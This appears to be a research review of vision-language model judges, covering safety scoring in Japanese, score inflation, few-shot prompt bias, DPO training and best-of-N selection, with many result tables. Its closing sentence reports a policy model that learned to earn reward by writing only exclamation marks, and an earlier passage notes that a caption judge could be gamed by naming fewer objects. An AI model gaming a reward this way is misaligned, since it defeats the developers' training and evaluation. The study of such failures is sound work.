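In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image and a reference answer each add to a judge's accuracy. They used prompts that are dangerous only when paired with a picture, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train. Five models wrote 400 responses in total, and people scored them from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant unsafe.

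Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o then scored the same responses. In the table, macro F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labeled unsafe, and precision is the share of responses labeled unsafe that actually were.

| Judge | Image | Reference answer | Macro F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
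| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Without a reference answer, the judges missed at least two-thirds of the unsafe responses, even with the image. The image raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.06 in three of the four comparisons. It made no difference to GPT-4o's F1 when a reference answer was available, probably because the reference already described the danger.

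When given a reference answer, GPT-4o began to mark down safe but curt replies, such as a plain "No", because they were less detailed than the reference, so 70% of its warnings were false alarms. Even with reference answers, the judges' agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.55, compared with 0.68 between the human annotators. Noe and colleagues tested only scoring, not whether comparing two responses would catch more of the unsafe ones.

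The image mattered even less in one captioning experiment. *VCap* (2026) describes training a captioning model with rewards from a judge that sees both the image and a reference caption. Removing the reference caption from the judge's input lowered the trained model's average score on one caption benchmark by 3.87 points, while removing the image lowered it by 0.48. On a second benchmark, the losses were 3.80 and 1.66 points. A good reference caption already describes most of what the judge needs to check, although the judge can't use it to confirm true details that the caption omits.

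### Scores that cluster or creep upwards

A judge that looks at the image can still use the scale badly. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three judges' scores with people's on 5,717 responses from MLLM-as-a-Judge, using a scale from 1 to 5. The judges gave exactly the same score as people only 32% to 34% of the time. The table shows how far their scores were above or below people's on average:

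| People's score | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 2 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| All responses | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Phi-4's overall error is close to zero, but it gave the worst responses almost 3 out of 5 on average. A developer who used its scores to filter out bad answers would keep many of those answers. Some of this overscoring is unavoidable, since a judge can't score a response below 1 and each label came from a single annotator, who will sometimes have been too harsh.

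Kumar and colleagues propose attaching a range to each score. They used half of the human-scored responses to learn how the probabilities a judge assigns to each score relate to people's scores, then calculated ranges that should contain the human score 90% of the time. For LLaVA-Critic, the average range was 3.05 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points, so a single score was a poor guide to the human score. On a captioning test with labels averaged over several annotators, the average width was 0.68. Developers can use the ranges to see which tasks a judge scores reliably, though the ranges don't correct the scores.

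The study recommends comparing responses directly where the ranges are wide. This is reasonable, but the study didn't test direct comparisons. It inferred how well the judges rank responses from the separate scores they gave.

Some judges score lower than people do. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* describes a 2026 judge that typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three people but ranked the tested models in the same order. In the Japanese study, however, Gemini 3 Flash scored all five models' responses too high, by 0.36 to 1.08 points on average. GPT-4o's largest overrating was 0.85 points, for GPT-5, a newer model from the same developer.

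The prompt can also inflate verdicts. Developers often include a few sample judgements to show the judge what they want, and the balance of those samples can influence its verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using answers to questions about videos. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't see the video. It reads the answer and a reference answer, then accepts or rejects the answer.

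They gave the judge four samples at a time and kept the 200 answers from each dataset the same. Two people also judged every answer, with Claude Opus 4.7 settling their disagreements. The table shows the percentage of answers accepted:

| Sample judgements | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptance, three rejections | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
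| Three acceptances, one rejection | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Samples that leaned towards acceptance raised the acceptance rate 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Samples that leaned equally far towards rejection had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so extra acceptances strengthen that tendency, while extra rejections must first overcome it.

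Only one set of samples leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The direction of the effect is still a concern because developers tend to choose good answers as samples. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test judges that compare two answers, where the equivalent mistake might be using samples in which the first answer usually wins. For accept-or-reject judging, developers can fix the problem at no cost by balancing the samples. With balanced samples, the acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus, although the judge still often disagreed with people about which answers to accept.

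## Does a better judge produce better models?

Using a judge's verdicts to train a policy model or to choose among its answers usually improves results. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on the judge's quality, because untrained judges also brought gains. Benchmarks for judges predicted a judge's usefulness well in one study and poorly in another.

### Training on the judge's choices

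Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used to train Critic-V, can also train a policy model to favour the better response in each preference pair. Before training, neither response's log-probability has changed, so the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If the better response's log-probability then rises by 2 and the worse one's falls by 3, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to −ln(sigmoid(0.1 × 5)), or 0.47.

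Xiong and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic to produce the pairs in a loop:

1. The policy model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The judge makes all 20 ordered comparisons among the five.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest total scores become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy model on these pairs, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round.

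They ran three rounds. A response's total score is

r_i = Σ_k a_ki − Σ_k a_ik

Here a_ki is the judge's score for response i relative to response k, and a_ik is its score for k relative to i. Suppose the second subscript marks the response shown second in the prompt, and the judge scores that response 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A response that wins all eight of its comparisons, four in each position, gets 4 − (−4) = 8. A judge that always preferred the second position would give every response 4 − 4 = 0, so the subtraction cancels a constant position bias.

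The table compares the policy model after training with each of three judges. LLaVA-in-the-Wild is a set of 60 open-ended questions. A GPT judge rates both the model's answers and the reference answers, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference rating.

| Judge that chose the pairs | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.7 | – |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 97.5 | 6.8 |
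| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, not trained as a judge | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 9.6 |

The untrained judge produced 82% of the full gain. Training the judge added 1.7 points, a small lead on 60 questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model generate several responses, compare them and learn from the comparisons, which a developer can do without training a judge.

The policy model trained with LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which learned from human labels, scored 4.01 on the hallucination benchmark MMHal, compared with 3.91 for the one trained with LLaVA-Critic. This fits the way the labels were made, since crowdworkers put avoiding hallucinations ahead of helpfulness. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy might prefer the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, even though the policy model trained with it scored lower on LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

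GPT models score the responses in both benchmarks, using prompts like those in LLaVA-Critic's training data. LLaVA-Critic learned to imitate the judgements of another GPT model, GPT-4o, and the policy model learned to write responses that LLaVA-Critic rated highly. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching GPT models' preferences, and the scores don't directly measure whether people would prefer the new responses.

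Li and colleagues' October 2026 study of judges trained without human labels included a control that the LLaVA-Critic comparison lacks. They also used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter policy model on pairs of its own responses. One set paired the responses that their scalar judge scored highest and lowest. Another used automatic checks of which answers were correct. For the control, they picked two responses at random and labelled one as better without judging either.

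They then had each model describe 500 photographs and used a program to compare the objects it mentioned with a list of the objects in each picture:

| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object | Object mentions that were absent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 words |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 words |
| Scalar judge's choices | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 words |
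| Automatically checked answers | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 words |

Training on random pairs reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 points for the scalar judge's pairs. But the scalar judge's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room to mention an absent object. The share of object mentions that refer to absent objects is less sensitive to length. Random pairs barely changed it, and the checked answers reduced it most. With only 500 captions, gaps of 2 or 3 points in the first column could be chance. Training also changed the model very little, with the loss falling from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68, so a longer run might have shown clearer differences between the judges.

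### Choosing one answer out of 128

Best-of-N is a more direct test of a judge because the policy model doesn't change. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* reports a version in which the same model writes and judges the answers. The model writes 128 answers to each question, with enough randomness to make them differ, then compares them in a knockout tournament. If it calls a tie, one of the two answers advances at random.

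The researchers compared this with majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and with using the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the judge:

| Method | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| Untrained judge | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
| Trained judge | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
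| A correct answer always found | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 |

The trained judge added 9.1 points on average over a single answer, about twice the untrained judge's 4.4. Judge training mattered more here than in LLaVA-Critic's preference training. The largest difference was on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with images, where the trained judge added 13.5 points and the untrained one 4.1.

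These gains require a lot of computation. Each question takes 128 answers and 127 comparisons, while majority voting needs no comparisons. Results with the trained judge kept improving as the number of answers rose from 2 to 64 and levelled off at around 128. Results with majority voting levelled off somewhere between 16 and 64.

The last row of the table makes the judge look worse than it is. It counts a question as solved if any of the 128 answers is right, and the researchers take the gap between this score and the judge's as evidence that the judge is "far from optimal". But on a multiple-choice question with five options, 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. On an open question, a model that is right in only 3% of its attempts still has a 98% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts.

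Many of those right answers will come from bad reasoning. A judge that reads the reasoning carefully may rightly reject them, even though the benchmark then marks the final answer wrong. The 97.7% on MathVision is therefore not a realistic target. A fairer ceiling would count only correct answers with sound reasoning, but someone would have to check the reasoning.

A comparison with a related model also suggests that judging ability matters. LLaVA-Critic-R1+, which is ThinkLite-VL with judge training added, is a worse judge than LLaVA-Critic-R1. On average, it scored 2.3 points higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1 with a single answer but 0.5 points lower with best-of-128. The researchers attribute the lost lead to its weaker judging. Its 128 answers also included a correct one slightly less often (91.4% of the time on average, compared with 93.9%), so the judge had slightly fewer chances to pick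 a correct answer.

### Why judge training improved the model's own answers

LLaVA-Critic-R1 also became better at answering questions, although it was trained only to compare other models' answers. The 5.7% average gain reported in the abstract is relative and includes two tests of judging. On the 22 question-answering benchmarks alone, the average score rose from 53.4 to 56.4.

The researchers suggest two causes. Judge training rewards the model for reasoning before it answers, a habit that could carry over to other questions. It also makes the model check which of two responses fits an image, which could help it read images better in general.

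To separate these, they tested the original model with a prompt to reason first. They also tested the control model that was rewarded only for the layout of its output.

| Model | General questions | Image reasoning | Charts | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 58.6 | 42.1 | 73.3 | 46.3 |
| Original, told to reason first | 57.4 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 49.3 |
| Layout reward only | 57.4 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 49.5 |
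| Full judge training | 60.7 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 53.2 |

About half of the gain on image reasoning and video comes from reasoning first. Reasoning first slightly lowered the scores on general questions and charts, so the gains there must come from the feedback on verdicts.

The researchers conclude that this feedback improved the model's visual perception. In one example, a chart shows the highest-grossing films in North America in 2018. The original model ranks *Avengers: Infinity War* first, with $678.82 million, but LLaVA-Critic-R1+ correctly reads that *Black Panther* made $700.06 million.

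Better perception is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Rewarding correct verdicts could also teach a model to check its work or consider alternatives, and either habit would help with the chart. Results on perception tests are also mixed. The model improved from 54.2 to 58.3 on Blink, which covers a range of visual tasks, and from 79.0 to 81.5 on V*, which involves finding small details. But it fell from 49.3 to 48.2 on a test of very simple visual tasks. Training a judge on pairs with the wrong images attached would test the perception explanation better, because it would keep the comparisons but remove any reason to look at the picture.

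The benefit also depends on the training method. Training the same model to imitate GPT-4o's critiques lowered its average score on general questions from 58.6 to between 56.0 and 57.1, and its average on charts also fell. Reinforcement learning also improved both judging and answering in two other models, MiMo-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-VL.

Judging and answering improved together for about the first 200 steps of training. After that, the judging score fluctuated, while the answering score peaked at around step 350 and then declined. The researchers treat the early correlation as evidence that better judging leads directly to better answering, but this evidence is weak because any two abilities that improve during the same training run will be correlated. Since the two scores later diverged, a developer who picks the version with the best judging score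 may not get the one that answers best.

### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

The best evidence that better judges produce better models comes from MMRB2. Hu and colleagues used seven general-purpose models as judges, each picking the best of eight answers through a knockout tournament. For each of MMRB2's four tasks, they chose a matching outside benchmark and generated answers with two policy models, one strong and one weaker. Judges with higher MMRB2 scores chose better answers, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and policy model.

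Some of the gains were large. When GPT-5 chose the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, rose from 32% to 45%. FLUX, an image generator, improved from 73% to 79% on a test of how well pictures match their prompts. Hu and colleagues saw consistent gains even for strong policy models. They did not use GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as judges because other benchmarks often use them to score results.

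Each correlation is based on only seven judges, so a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. All eight correlations were high, which makes a fluke less likely, but they aren't independent because they use the same judges. In the EMMA result, the judge, GPT-5, was also much stronger than the policy model. It may have solved many of the questions itself and looked for the matching answer, so this result doesn't show what a judge can do for a model as capable as itself.

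An earlier result agrees with MMRB2. Li and colleagues reported that VL-RewardBench scores correlated above 0.9 with best-of-N accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with images, when the judges wrote their verdicts as text.

Their own scalar judges behaved differently. They tested two of them on 500 difficult questions about photographs, choosing from 16 answers by either a 2-billion-parameter or an 8-billion-parameter policy model:

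| Method | Answers by 2B model | Answers by 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, most likely wording | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| 2B scalar judge | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B scalar judge | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Untrained 2B model's probabilities | 71.4% | 76.0% |

The 8B judge scored slightly higher than the 2B judge on VL-RewardBench but did worse on the larger model's answers. Neither judge did much better than an untrained model that chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

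The set of answers being judged mattered more. The 8B policy model often repeated the same wrong answer, so majority voting barely helped and almost any outside judge did better. But on MathVista and MMMU, where the most common answer was usually a good guide to the correct one, majority voting beat the scalar judge by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Judge benchmarks don't measure how often a particular policy model repeats its mistakes.

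Captions were harder for these judges. They had learned to prefer human captions to altered copies, and when Li and colleagues added a single error to each of the policy model's captions, the judges preferred the original at least 93% of the time. But they couldn't tell which of 16 unaltered captions was the most accurate, and the ones they chose were no better than the caption the model wrote by default.

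Li and colleagues then retrained a 2B judge on the policy models' own successes and failures. Automatic checks found correct and incorrect answers among the 16 candidates for each question, and a similar check found captions that mentioned absent objects. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from question answering. The retrained judge then chose the best of 16 captions for two sets of photographs. The table shows the percentage of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better:

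| Captions | Default caption | 8B judge, altered captions | 2B judge, retrained | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B model | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B model | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B model | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B model | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

On average, the retrained judge's choices were 5.1 points better than the default captions, with no change to the policy models. When Li and colleagues left the second set of photographs out of the training pairs, the judge still achieved a 4.1-point reduction on it, so it hadn't merely memorised those pictures.

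Yet the retrained judge scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the judge it replaced. Even on that benchmark's hallucination pairs, it fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. The detailed results don't quite support the abstract's claim that the retrained judge scored lower on every judge benchmark. On MMRB2's reasoning pairs, it scored 53.9%, up from 53.3%. A 4B judge that continued from its earlier training, instead of starting afresh, also improved slightly on VL-RewardBench, from 68.0% to 69.0%.

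The same approach worked for generated pictures, though less conclusively. On 160 difficult prompts, a judge retrained on checked successes and failures chose a picture that passed an automatic check 5.4 percentage points more often than random selection did (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3 points).

The findings from MMRB2 and Li and colleagues can both hold because they compare different kinds of judge. MMRB2 compares general-purpose models, whose scores can differ by 20 points or more. A model that understands images better will tend to do well both on the benchmark and in best-of-N. Li and colleagues compared small scoring heads on closely related models. Retraining a head changes which differences between answers it rewards without making the underlying model more capable, so the head can get better at one task and worse at another.

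The benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble best-of-N selection. MMRB2 often compares two responses from the same model, and Hu and colleagues matched each of its tasks with a similar outside test. VL-RewardBench mostly contains other models' mistakes, so scores on it may be a weak guide to how well a judge can pick the best of a particular policy model's captions.

The retrained judge had an advantage over the general-purpose judges because the same program labelled its training caption pairs and measured its success. That program looks only for a fixed set of objects, so a judge could do well by choosing captions that mention fewer objects, even if they get colours wrong or leave out most of the scene. The 5.1-point reduction is therefore good evidence that the judge learned to avoid captions that mention absent objects, but not that it chose better captions overall. A second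 measure of accuracy, with a check on how much each caption describes, would help settle this.

Li and colleagues recommend testing a judge on samples from the policy model it will be used with. This is sensible for best-of-N, but other factors also matter when the judge is used to train a policy model. Across 113 scalar and other reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of text judges, strongly predicted best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the judge and the policy model came from the same model family. *RewardBench 2* cites earlier work by Razin and colleagues showing that the spread of a judge's scores matters as well as its accuracy. If a judge gives nearly the same score to all of a policy model's answers, it provides little guidance on which to make more likely.

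The policy model's answers also change during training, so a judge that works well on current answers may fail on later ones. For example, the policy model trained by Yang and colleagues learned to earn reward by writing only exclamation marks.
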